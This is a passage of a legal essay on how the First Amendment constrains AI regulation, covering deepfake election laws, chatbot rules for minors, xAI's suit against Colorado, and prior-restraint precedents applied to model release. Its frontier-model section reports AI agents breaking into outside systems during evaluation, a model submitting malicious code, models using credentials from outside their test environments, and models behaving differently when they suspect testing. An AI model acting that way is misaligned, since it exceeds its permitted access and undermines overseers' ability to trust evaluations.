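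In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge John Mendez of the federal district court in eastern California struck the law down. He found that it was content-based because it singled out candidates, officials and voting equipment. He also found that it discriminated by speaker, since broadcasters could use a disclaimer where others faced a ban, as could candidates who faked recordings of themselves. He called it viewpoint-based because it banned deepfakes that harmed a candidate but not those that flattered one. This last step is debatable, because defamation law also punishes only harmful falsehoods and is not generally considered biased against criticism.

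California argued that the law covered only a modern form of defamation or fraud. Mendez disagreed, because AB 2839 applied even if the fake harmed no one and no voter relied on it. Applying strict scrutiny, he accepted that the state had a compelling interest in honest elections, citing the January 2024 robocalls in which a voice resembling Joe Biden's told New Hampshire voters to stay home. But the state had the burden of proof, and it hadn't shown that milder measures would fail. It could rely on existing defamation and privacy law, ban false statements about when and where to vote, or limit lawsuits to candidates who had suffered real harm. California's expert testified that deepfakes spread too fast for anyone to correct them, while the plaintiffs' expert pointed to crowd-sourced corrections and the chatbot Grok as tools already in use.

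Mendez also found the law too vague. California's lawyers couldn't say whether Kohls's video violated it, and the phrase "electoral prospects" gave speakers no workable standard. Satirists who can't tell which jokes are legal will drop some that are. The disclaimer didn't save the law either, because labeling a parody gives away the joke in advance.

The companion law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove deepfakes of candidates that users reported close to an election, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). The Washington Times (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down on a different ground, holding that it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that shields online services from liability for what other people post. California appealed in September 2025. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's summary,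 the plaintiffs' brief of March 2026 defends the ruling on AB 2655 and adds First Amendment arguments against the law. The *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026), filed by free-speech groups, also supports the plaintiffs.

Two other federal courts have since ruled similarly. Hawaii's Act 191 punished reckless distribution of deceptive media that risked harming a candidate's prospects or changing how people vote. In early 2026 Judge Shanlyn Park ruled against it because it discriminated by content and speaker and because the state hadn't shown that existing laws were inadequate, according to The Christian Post's *Court sides with The Babylon Bee, blocks Hawaii anti-deepfake law*. She also objected to the word "risk", and Fox News' *Babylon Bee touts legal win over Hawaii government's 'war against political memes'* quotes her concern that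 an agency assessing risk would rely on its own biases.

The Montana case involved material that was less obviously satire. A political committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates in its flyers, and three candidates complained to the state. In September 2026 a federal judge held that Montana's deepfake law restricted speech based on its content and viewpoint and was too broad for its purpose. According to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*, the injunction protects only the committee and its treasurer, so Montana can still enforce the law against others.

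All these laws regulate people who spread deepfakes, but Minnesota has gone further by regulating the tools used to make them. Its HF 1606, in force since 1 August 2026, bans technology that adds a realistic "intimate part" to someone's picture, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI, which makes Grok, argues that the ban is content-based and overbroad. A judge refused to suspend the ban in September, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and hadn't shown irreparable harm, and xAI appealed (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*). The ruling therefore does little to settle whether the ban violates free-speech rights. An overbreadth argument would depend on how many lawful uses the ban covers, such as a painter's studies or an adult's pictures of themselves, compared with the abusive images it was meant to stop.

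### Chatbots and minors

States have more power to restrict what minors see. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, 6–3, a Texas law requiring websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their material is sexual and harmful to minors. The majority reasoned that minors have no right to see such material, and that if a state may keep it from them, it may also require proof of age. It applied intermediate scrutiny because it found that the law burdened adults only incidentally. The dissenters would have applied strict scrutiny, as the Court had in earlier cases about online pornography. Masnick and Gellis, of the technology site Techdirt, consider those cases effectively overturned and warn that age checks will spread to other kinds of website.

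Laws restricting minors' access to online services have spread, with mixed results in court. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit upheld an Ohio law restricting minors' use of social media. MediaPost's *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds* (2026) reports that a federal judge blocked Nebraska's age-verification and parental-consent rules the same month. In November the Fifth Circuit lifted an injunction against Mississippi's age checks, but only because the trade group NetChoice hadn't presented enough evidence about each of its members' sites (Biometric Update's *Mississippi age checks survive court challenge as Indiana hits VPN limits*). *Paxton* gives these laws less support than their defenders suggest, because its reasoning starts from material that minors have no right to see, and most of what a teenager reads on social media or hears from a chatbot isn't that kind of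 material.

The proposed federal GUARD Act has the same weakness. It would bar anyone under 18 from using an AI companion, meaning a chatbot designed to simulate friendship, companionship, emotional interaction or therapy. Companies would have to verify ages with a government ID, bank or app-store data, or similar evidence. A company whose product drew children into sexually explicit conversations or pushed them towards self-harm would face criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026).

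*Paxton* most strongly supports the provisions on sexual conversations, at least where the conversation would be obscene for minors. The committee also removed wording that would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of such conversations. That risk standard would have been open to Judge Park's objection to Hawaii's law.

The GUARD Act's ban on companions is harder to defend. Deciding whether a chatbot simulates friendship requires looking at what it says, though the ban's sponsors could argue that it regulates a product's design. A court that saw the ban as a restriction on content would apply strict scrutiny and ask whether a milder rule would work. Senator Ted Cruz and three colleagues have proposed a milder rule, the CHATBOT Act, which relies on parental controls and consent that vary with the child's age (Nhando, 2026, *Lawsuits Exposed How Chatbots Endanger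 Children*). In 2000 the Supreme Court struck down limits on sexual cable programmes because parents could ask their cable company to block the channels. A government defending the GUARD Act would have to explain why parental controls wouldn't also work for chatbots.

It would also need to explain who the ban covers. For example, a 15-year-old might practise Spanish with a cheerful invented character that remembers her exams and asks how they went. The character is meant to teach, but it does so by simulating friendship. According to The Western Journal's *Senators Push Crackdown on AI Chatbots* (2026), the digital-rights group EFF objects that important definitions in the revised bill remain unclear.

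In March 2026 the Ninth Circuit lifted most of an injunction against California's Age-Appropriate Design Code, a law on children's data and online products. It held that covering sites "likely to be accessed by children" doesn't by itself make a law content-based. But it refused to let the state enforce limits on using children's data in ways that are materially detrimental to them or not in their best interests. Johnson (2026), in *The Ninth Circuit Provides a Potential Roadmap for Future Child Safety Laws*, explains that businesses couldn't tell whether lost sleep or hurt feelings counted as a detriment. Johnson, whose organisation supported the law in court, sees the decision as good news for lawmakers who draft carefully. CNA's *US appeals court voids much of injunction against California children's online safety* reports that the court also found the rule on "dark patterns", manipulative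 interfaces used to collect data, too vague.

The decision binds federal courts in California, so it strengthens FIRE's objection to the word "excessive" in SB 1119's rule on flattering minors. The statute's rule on encouraging suicide is much clearer.

Many more laws of this kind are likely. White & Case's *AI meets the gavel* lists chatbot statutes in California, Washington and Oregon. Ambrose's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) reports that legislators had introduced nearly 100 state bills on chatbot safety by August 2026. Ambrose opposes bans and age checks and prefers parental controls and narrow safeguards, which would also be easier to defend in court.

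Chatbot developers may have to rely on the First Amendment more than social media companies do. In July 2026 the Fifth Circuit relied on Section 230 to block a Texas rule requiring platforms to filter posts that promote self-harm, eating disorders and similar conduct, though it upheld the law's age checks (CNA's *US appeals court blocks part of Texas children's online safety law*). Section 230 covers information that someone else provides, but a chatbot composes its own answers, so its developer has a weaker claim to that protection.

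### xAI's suit against Colorado

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, dealt with models that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful differential impact as well as deliberate bias. The definition excluded using AI to widen an applicant pool to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Each violation could cost $20,000.

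In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed that April, xAI argues that Colorado's law would force it to change Grok's answers to match the state's opinions on race. According to The National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026), xAI says it would have to retrain Grok, reweight its data or add guardrails to comply. The company also argues that the law's exemption for diversity proves viewpoint discrimination, because Colorado permitted the unequal treatment it approved of and banned the rest. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, supports xAI by citing the 1995 decision on the Boston parade, in which the Supreme Court refused to let a state use an anti-discrimination law to change a private speaker's message. xAI's complaint also claims that the law is vague and regulates business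 outside Colorado.

xAI's argument is strongest for open-ended answers. If Colorado had required Grok to describe the causes of racial inequality in a particular way, the law would very probably have failed. But the statute applied where someone used a model's output as a basis for a consequential decision. A score that pushes an applicant to the bottom of a pile resembles the hiring practice in *Sorrell* more than it resembles a parade, and a state may ban discrimination in hiring even though employers use words to carry it out. The exemption is also less clearly about opinions than xAI suggests, since an employer could widen its pool of applicants without expressing any view. The difficulty for Colorado was that the same model writes essays and ranks résumés, and retraining it for one task can change how it performs the other.

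The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April with a different constitutional argument. It alleges that the law violates equal protection, the guarantee that government treat people equally whatever their race or sex. It argues that the law makes companies correct unintended disparities between groups but exempts some discrimination that favours diversity. A court could accept that argument without deciding whether Grok's output is speech.

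No court has yet had to choose between these theories. On 27 April a magistrate judge approved Colorado's agreement not to enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drops the duty to prevent discrimination and mainly requires notices, explanations and human review, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026). The state adopted final rules in late November, and Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that xAI then had 28 days to seek its injunction. If it does, it will no longer have its strongest ground for a challenge, the duty to prevent discrimination. The new law regulates much less of what Grok may produce, so the outcome would depend mostly on the rules for compelled disclosure.

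### Political slant and the values of a model

The federal government opposes Colorado's influence over models but has tried to exert its own. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and the White House budget office issued purchasing rules in December. A government has wide freedom to decide what it buys, but it may not use a contract to control what the contractor says elsewhere. In 2013 the Supreme Court held that Congress couldn't make health charities adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding, because the condition reached beyond the funded programme. A developer that can sell agencies a separately configured model therefore has a weak legal claim, but one that had to retrain the version it sells to everyone would have a stronger one.

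Another plan uses consumer protection law. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, to explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs. Colorado's law was the order's main example. If the FTC applied the same theory directly to developers, it would treat ideological bias in a model as a deceptive practice.

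Part of that theory is sound. If a company advertises a politically neutral chatbot and secretly instructs it to favour one party, its advertising is misleading, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. The FTC could prove the case from the advertisement and the secret instruction without deciding which party deserves favour. But if the company never promised neutrality, the FTC would have to decide what counts as an unbiased answer on abortion or immigration, and a rule punishing other answers would be viewpoint-based. In *Moody v. NetChoice* the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to advance its own vision of ideological balance. xAI relies on that passage against Colorado, and it applies equally to federal officials.

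The most direct way to control a model's slant would be to regulate the document that sets its values. Some developers write such a document in ordinary English, describing how a model should behave and what it should value, and then train the model to follow it. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (Frazier and McMullan, 2026) argues that these documents would give a regulator more influence over a model's values than anything else it could regulate, and that rules on their contents conflict with the First Amendment.

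The argument doesn't depend on whether outputs or weights are speech, because people write these documents for other people to read, as a newspaper's editors write a style guide. A law requiring a company to endorse patriotism or racial equity in its document would tell the company what to write. The government's best reply is that the document also has a function, because training turns its sentences into behaviour much as a computer turns source code into a running program. *Corley*, the DVD case, would then allow a rule aimed at the behaviour. For example, a ban on systems that operate a bank account without permission could apply to a company whatever its document contains. The reply is weaker for political values, because the behaviour the government wants to change is the expression of opinions.

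### Three drafts of one safety rule

Suppose a legislature wants to stop models from helping people commit mass violence, and it passes a law that reads: "A developer must not let its model provide dangerous information." The law is content-based, and no category of unprotected speech covers what it restricts. It is also vague, since almost any useful knowledge can be dangerous. For example, information about which household cleaners produce toxic gas when mixed is dangerous, even when it appears as a safety warning on the bottle. A cautious developer would block such warnings, along with much of chemistry and medicine. A court could strike the law down as vague or overbroad without deciding whether preventing mass violence is a compelling interest.

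A narrower bill makes it a crime to "knowingly give another person usable instructions for making a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon". It is still content-based but much clearer, especially if it defines "usable" by the quantities and steps that a reader would need. The Supreme Court has also accepted that a knowledge requirement can make a law less vague. If the speaker only has to know that the instructions would work, the bill covers a professor teaching biodefence, and the government would have to justify it under strict scrutiny. The government might succeed, given the harm involved and the small amount of speech covered.

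The bill would be safer if the speaker also had to know that the recipient planned an attack. A federal statute already takes this approach to explosives and weapons of mass destruction. It punishes teaching someone to make them if the teacher intends the teaching to be used in a violent federal crime or knows that the student plans one. Such teaching is close to ordinary aiding and abetting. In 1997 a federal appeals court let the families of murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers, after the publisher conceded for the purposes of the case that it had intended to help murderers.

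But the more closely the bill follows that model, the less it does about AI developers. A company's staff don't read each conversation as it happens, so they rarely know what a particular user intends. Prosecutors might show that managers released a model knowing from tests that it gave complete instructions to anyone who asked. That would prove the managers knew of a general tendency, but it may not satisfy a statute that requires knowledge of a particular person's plan.

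Under the third bill, as in ordinary negligence law, a developer is liable for physical injuries that result from its failure to design a system with reasonable care. A facial challenge would be difficult because the bill mentions no topic and courts have long accepted "reasonable care" despite its imprecision. Constitutional problems would arise in individual lawsuits. A damages award counts as government action, and if the only defect a plaintiff can identify is that the model expressed a harmful idea, the award punishes the expression of that idea.

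The suit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had used ChatGPT, shows how plaintiffs try to avoid basing liability on the opinions a model expresses. His family alleges that OpenAI's system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, some with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a session or alerted his parents. OpenAI answers that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times, as Nhando reports. A jury could find that the company should have acted on those flags without condemning any opinion the model expressed. The defence would reply that ending a conversation because of its subject restricts speech, and that developers who fear such verdicts will make their models refuse to discuss suicide at all, even with people asking for help.

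## How courts weigh safety and national-security reasons

Whichever of these drafts a legislature chose, its lawyers would have to persuade a court that the danger justified the restriction. They would almost certainly cite public safety or national security, and judges rarely deny that either is important. The disputes are usually about how much proof the government needs and how much speech it may restrict with that proof.

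### Interest, evidence and fit

Congress might bar developers from releasing a model until officials had tested whether it could break into computer networks. If that law restricted speech, a court would first consider the government's interest in it. Protecting hospitals and power stations from hackers is plainly a compelling interest, but judges also ask how much a law adds to existing protection. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to minors partly as a help to parents. The Supreme Court found that the industry's voluntary ratings already gave parents most of that help. About 20% of under-17s could still buy games rated for adults, but the Court saw no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward the state's goal. Developers already test their models for hacking ability, so Congress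 would have to explain what official tests would catch that theirs miss.

The court would then look for evidence of the danger and, finally, consider which models the law covers. A law that also held back translation models with no hacking ability would restrict too much speech. If the law exempted some of the most capable models for no good reason, judges would suspect that lawmakers had another purpose.

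### Proof and prediction

California lost *Brown* mainly on the evidence. It admitted that it couldn't show a direct causal link between violent games and harm to children, and asked the Court to accept the legislature's prediction instead. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, refused because the law was content-based, which meant that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and "ambiguous proof will not suffice". Nearly all the studies showed only correlation, and the effects were tiny. In one, children who had just played a violent game were more likely to complete "explo_e" as "explode" than as "explore". California's main expert had testified that Bugs Bunny cartoons had the same effects, yet the state didn't restrict cartoons. The law also let a parent, aunt or uncle give a child the restricted games.

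California had taken its argument about prediction from a case about cable television. In 1992 Congress required cable companies to carry local broadcast stations because it expected that many stations would otherwise be dropped from cable and decline or close. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement 5–4 in *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), known as *Turner II*. The rule was content-neutral, so the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and asked only whether Congress had drawn "reasonable inferences based on substantial evidence". Congress had held three years of hearings, and the parties spent another 18 months gathering facts for the trial court, whose record ran to tens of thousands of pages. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, dissenting, accepted that Congress deserves deference but insisted that judges have an independent duty to examine its reasons.

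In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the government even though it agreed that the law was content-based as applied to the plaintiffs, so the difference between content-based and content-neutral laws doesn't explain the result. The federal statute makes it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups that the State Department has designated as terrorist. The plaintiffs wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, to settle disputes peacefully under international law. The Court considered the statute content-based as applied to them because it allowed general conversation with the group but not specialised advice.

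The government's evidence was hardly more specific than California's. A State Department official said in an affidavit that any support for such groups was highly likely to end up helping their terrorism. Chief Justice John Roberts added that the party might use peace talks to buy time and rearm. The dissenters wanted specific proof that these lessons would lead to attacks. Roberts called that requirement dangerous, because officials dealing with foreign threats must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence". But he wrote that the Court would respect only the government's view of the facts, not its reading of the First Amendment.

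The Court relied on both precedents in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025). Congress had ordered ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company, to sell the app or lose the American services the app needed to operate. The government feared that China would use the app to collect personal data on 170 million Americans. TikTok replied that China was unlikely to do so because it had better ways of spying. The justices unanimously upheld the law. They assumed that it restricted speech, treated data protection as a content-neutral aim, and applied intermediate scrutiny. Congress could act without proof that China had taken any data, because it could reasonably infer that China might.

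The level of scrutiny therefore explains much of the difference between *Brown* and the cable and TikTok cases. *Humanitarian Law Project* shows that the subject also matters. Judges think they can evaluate psychological studies as well as a state legislature can, but they don't receive intelligence briefings. Paradis, who argues for strict scrutiny of laws on language models, accepts that laws have sometimes survived it in national-security cases.

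Courts' deference also depends on who made the prediction. All three laws that survived were acts of Congress, and under *Turner II* courts defer more to Congress's findings than to an agency's. A federal statute based on long hearings about AI-assisted hacking would have a good claim to deference, while a letter the Commerce Department drafted in a week would have a weaker one. A state could describe the same danger, but it couldn't claim special knowledge of foreign threats.

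The surviving laws also left a lot of speech unrestricted. The plaintiffs in *Humanitarian Law Project* could still praise the Kurdish group, join it and campaign independently for its cause. This limits Mark and Scher's argument that releasing a dangerous open model is like giving terrorists material support because both save them resources. A developer that publishes weights for anyone to download isn't coordinating with a terrorist group, and Roberts considered coordination essential. The comparison works better for a ban on customising a model for a designated group. In *TikTok*, the Court also stressed that its holding was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control over the app, so the decision offers less support for restricting an American developer that serves American customers.

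### Blocking a publication in advance

The material-support law punishes people after they speak, and the Court upheld the TikTok law without applying the special burden the government bears when it seeks a prior restraint. The government usually has to prove much more when it asks a judge to stop a particular publication.

The rule comes from *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). A state court had used a law against "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" periodicals to shut down a Minneapolis newspaper that accused officials of protecting gangsters. The Supreme Court reversed the order, 5–4, because preventing this kind of censorship was the chief purpose of press freedom. The Court allowed a few exceptions. In wartime, for example, the government could stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships or the locations of soldiers.

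The government tried to extend that exception in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971), the Pentagon Papers case, to stop two newspapers from publishing a classified history of American decisions on Vietnam. Four days after hearing the argument, the Court ruled 6–3 for the newspapers. Its unsigned opinion is a few paragraphs long and doesn't explain what evidence would have been enough to block publication. All nine justices also wrote separately, as Fornieri notes in *New York Times Co. v. United States*, an introduction to the case. Lawyers therefore look for a test in the concurring opinions.

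Justices Hugo Black and William Douglas thought that the government could never stop the press from publishing news. Justice William Brennan would have let the government block publication only if it proved that publication must "inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something like the loss of a troopship at sea. He was willing to assume that the government might also be justified, even in peacetime, in suppressing information that could set off a nuclear holocaust. Justice Potter Stewart believed that publishing some of the documents would harm the national interest, but he voted for the newspapers because he couldn't say that it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people.

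Mark and Scher, like many lawyers, treat Stewart's words as the Court's test. Only Justice Byron White joined his opinion, but Black, Douglas and Brennan wanted at least as much proof, so a majority would have required at least that much in that case. However, no statute authorised the government's request. White relied on this, and Stewart said that courts would have to consider any law Congress passed to authorise such proceedings. Congress could therefore improve the government's chances by authorising officials to seek orders against dangerous models, although nobody knows by how much.

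Whether the same burden would apply to a model depends on why officials want to hold it back. If they fear what it would explain to readers, their order resembles the one against the newspapers. If they fear that it will break into networks on its own, they can argue that they are regulating what software does, as in the DVD case. Mark and Scher's prediction that a licensing scheme would survive depends on the *Freedman* safeguards, the procedural protections required of film censors. Developers could reply by citing Brennan, who considered *Freedman* irrelevant to the newspapers because it concerned allegedly obscene films, and obscenity is unprotected.

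### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government did have a statute. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It", by Howard Morland. The Atomic Energy Act bars people from disclosing data on nuclear weapons if they have reason to believe it will injure the United States or help a foreign nation. It covers such data even if a private citizen worked it out independently. In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren (1979) blocked the article in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*

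Warren found that Morland's article could help a medium-sized nation avoid dead ends in building a hydrogen bomb. He didn't think that it would let anyone build one in a basement, since a country would still need advanced industry and a team of skilled scientists. He recalled that French physicists in the 1930s had neglected a seemingly elementary point about chain reactions, and that no other nuclear physicist had noticed for about a year. Only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, and he thought that a delay could be important even if others would get it eventually.

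He then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom but could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all" and could never be corrected. Warren called this a "disparity of risk". He concluded that the government had also met Stewart's test, but that is hard to reconcile with his finding that the article might speed up another country's weapons programme, because the test requires that publication *surely* cause immediate damage.

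The magazine argued that the secret was already public. Scientists said in an affidavit reprinted in *The United States vs. The Progressive* that many competent researchers could probably work it out from published sources. Warren disagreed, citing the physicist Hans Bethe, who had sworn that the public literature didn't reveal the design ideas in the article.

Events soon supported the magazine. A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter wrote an article on thermonuclear weapons after a week's research in public libraries. In a recording held by MPR (1979), a speaker for *The Progressive* explained that the court order barred him from saying whether the article was accurate. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found detailed reports on hydrogen bombs at the Los Alamos laboratory's public library, and the government responded by classifying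 the reports and closing the library. The government also classified a letter in which physicists listed public sources for the secret, and seven newspapers printed the letter. When the magazine asked Warren to lift his order, he answered in a classified opinion that the defendants never got to read.

The government dropped the case after other publications printed the secret, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* recounts. The restrictions had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. No higher court ruled on Warren's reasoning, so his decision doesn't bind other judges. It remains the closest precedent for holding back technical information because of a possible catastrophe. Warren also relayed the Federation of American Scientists' warning that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might one day raise the same problem.

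### Gravity and improbability

Warren's comparison resembles a formula that Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1950, when he upheld the convictions of American Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the government's violent overthrow. Hand asked whether the gravity of the evil, "discounted by its improbability", justified restricting as much speech as was necessary to avoid the danger. The Supreme Court adopted the formula when it affirmed the convictions in *Dennis v. United States* (1951). In symbols, a restriction is justified if

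P × G > B

where P is the probability of the harm, G is its gravity and B is the burden on speech. More exactly, P should be the amount by which the restriction lowers the probability, since the government gains nothing from stopping speech if the harm will happen anyway.

The invented figures below compare a newspaper story that reveals a troopship's route with the release of a model that could help someone design a deadly virus.

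| Publication | Added chance of the disaster | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troopship's route | 95% | 200 | 190 |
| Model that could help design a virus | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) | 5,000,000 | 500 |
| The same model when a similar one is already public | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 5,000,000 | 50 |

Hand's formula supports stopping the model in the second row more strongly than stopping the newspaper, but Stewart's test gives the opposite result. The story about the troopship will almost certainly lead to deaths within days. Releasing the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster. For that to happen, someone would have to decide to attack, get past the model's safeguards, obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory, which could take months or years. The expected harm from the model is larger, but it is not certain, direct or immediate.

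Hand's formula can also favour a short delay over a ban. If a 30-day hold let officials find and fix half the danger, it would prevent 250 of the 500 expected deaths while restricting speech only modestly. A permanent ban would prevent all 500 but would also deny everyone the model's lawful uses. A judge would still have to decide how many expected deaths justify a month's delay for millions of users, because the formula doesn't set that threshold.

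The probability is an even bigger problem, because nobody can measure the chance of a kind of attack that has never happened. If the true figure for the virus were 1 in 100 million instead of 1 in 10,000, expected deaths would fall from 500 to 0.05. An official who wanted to stop a publication could almost always do so by imagining a large enough disaster. *Dennis* is an example of this danger, because the Court let the government imprison party leaders without showing that any uprising was close. In 1969 the Court adopted today's stricter incitement test for people who advocate lawbreaking, replacing this approach.

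The Court didn't abandon the formula altogether. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), it used Hand's words to review an order that barred reporters from publishing a murder suspect's confession before trial. But it also asked whether milder measures would protect the trial and whether the order would work, and it struck the order down. In a town of 850 people, nearly everyone would have heard the rumours even with the order in place.

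A strict requirement of immediate harm has a serious drawback when the harm is irreversible, as Warren saw. Nobody can recall model weights once they are published, so a judge inclined to make an exception to Stewart's test would have a better reason to do so for the release of weights than for a hosted model.

### The evidence about frontier models

Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that nobody had yet demonstrated AI's destructive potential the way a test explosion demonstrates a bomb's. They concluded that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones. A government lawyer in late 2026 would have more evidence to cite. In July 2026, AI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into an outside company's systems, and independent evaluators published an investigation. In a government institute's test that month, a model submitted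 malicious code to a real software project. Developers have also published results showing that some of their models used files or passwords from outside the test environment.

This record would probably support a content-neutral federal statute on hacking ability. Under *TikTok*, Congress can act on reasonable inferences from substantial evidence without waiting for a disaster, and these agents had already attacked real systems. The evidence is also much more direct than the psychological studies in *Brown*, because investigators could trace particular actions to particular models.

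This evidence would give less support to a rule on releasing models to the public. The agents in the July break-in were working for their own developer during an evaluation, and some tests in which models misbehaved ran with safeguards switched off. A review just before public launch would come too late to prevent an incident during testing. A challenger would argue that the evidence justifies better containment in the laboratory, a different and probably less restrictive measure.

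Evidence about hacking also proves little about biological weapons. To justify holding back a model because of the risk of biological weapons, the government would need to show that the model gives an attacker significantly more help than textbooks, search engines and existing models do. Correct answers to virology questions are only partial evidence of this, because someone who has the answers may still be unable to grow a virus. A controlled trial could measure the added help by giving some volunteers the model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they carry out a harmless laboratory task.

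Evaluators have also found that newer models more often suspect they are being tested, so a model's behaviour in a test may not predict its behaviour in use. In court, the government could argue that this makes a reassuring result unreliable, and the developer could argue the same about an alarming one. The uncertainty would probably favour Congress under intermediate scrutiny, but it would count against the government under *Brown*.

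The government's most persuasive evidence may be secret. If a model produced a usable weapon design for a government laboratory, officials wouldn't want to file the transcript publicly. In *TikTok* the government submitted classified material that the company and its lawyers couldn't see. The Court relied only on the public record. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately that secret evidence raises "obvious constitutional concerns" and suggested that Congress or the committee that drafts court rules might find a fairer way to use it. Without such a procedure, the government might have to either reveal its best evidence or defend the restriction without it.

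### When rivals have the same ability

A developer ordered to hold back a model will often point to a competitor's model that can do the same things. This may mean that the government has unfairly singled out one company, or that the order is useless because attackers can use the other model.

Unequal treatment was an important complaint in *Brown*, where California restricted video games but not cartoons with the same effects. TikTok similarly complained that it was singled out when other apps also collect large amounts of data. It lost because the Court saw good reason to treat it differently and allowed Congress to address one part of a problem at a time. An order against one American developer would be harder to defend if a domestic rival sold an equally capable model without restriction. Judges might then suspect favouritism or punishment, especially if the developer had criticised the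 administration.

Whether the order would be useless is a question of evidence. Under *Nebraska Press*, a court must ask whether a prior restraint would work, and White doubted in 1971 that orders against newspapers could achieve much once so many people had copies of the documents. In the third row of the table, where a similar model is already public, holding back the new one prevents 50 expected deaths instead of 500.

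The government can answer that "similar" models often differ in ways that matter to an attacker. A rival might offer its model only through a website, with filters and staff who watch for misuse, while the new developer plans to publish weights that anyone can strip of safeguards. Judge Warren similarly reasoned that scattered facts about the hydrogen bomb may be less dangerous than an article that selects and connects them. But his experience also gives judges reason to be cautious about government claims of secrecy. He accepted the government's assurance that the secret was safe, and a newspaper reporter then pieced together the basic idea after a week of research in public libraries.

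Even when a new hosted model is better at hacking than any downloadable model, its lead is temporary. If the lead is six months, a hold on the hosted model might give software companies time to repair the flaws it can find, particularly if they can use the model themselves. After that, attackers would be able to download an equivalent, and the hold would mostly affect lawful users. An order with no end date would then be difficult to justify, even if officials had excellent evidence when they issued it.

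## The procedures a law requiring approval before release needs

If releasing a model is speech, a licensing law needs more than evidence of danger to be valid. It must also limit how long officials can take to decide, what they may consider, and how hard it is for a developer to get a court to review the decision. The Supreme Court developed most of these limits between 1961 and 2004, in cases about film censors, newspaper racks, adult bookshops and rallies in parks.

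### Film censors

In 1907 Chicago began requiring a police permit for every film shown in the city. Other cities and several states set up censorship boards, and in 1915 the Supreme Court allowed them because it considered showing films "a business, pure and simple". In 1952 the Court reversed itself and held that the First Amendment protects films. The boards kept operating, so distributors began to challenge the permit requirement itself.

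In *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961), a distributor paid the permit fee for the film *Don Juan* but refused to let the censors watch it. The company argued that Chicago had to wait until the film was showing and then prosecute if it was obscene. The Court disagreed, 5–4. The majority saw no absolute right to show every film at least once, because some films are obscene and therefore unprotected. Chief Justice Earl Warren's dissent described how Chicago's censors had banned newsreels of police shooting at picketing workers, and how those in Memphis had banned a comedy because a black character was "too familiar". The majority didn't consider such abuses, since the company had challenged only the duty to submit the film. *Times Film* therefore supports the idea that a government may examine expression before release, but it doesn't address what procedures the government must follow.

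The Supreme Court set out the required procedures in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Ronald Freedman, who managed a Baltimore cinema, was convicted of showing *Revenge at Daybreak* without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. Maryland conceded that the board would have approved the film, but the Court unanimously reversed his conviction because the licensing procedure was unlawful. Justice William Brennan reasoned that because a censor's business is to censor, a censor is likely to give free expression less weight than a judge would. He required three safeguards.

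The first is a short deadline, fixed by law, for the censor to either license the film or go to court to stop it. Maryland's statute set no time limit. A hold on the film before a judge rules may only preserve the status quo, and only for the shortest fixed period that allows a sound decision.

The second procedure is a prompt court ruling. In Maryland the exhibitor had to start the appeal, and the film stayed banned in the meantime. In the one reported case that showed how long this took, the exhibitor waited four months for a first ruling and six for final victory.

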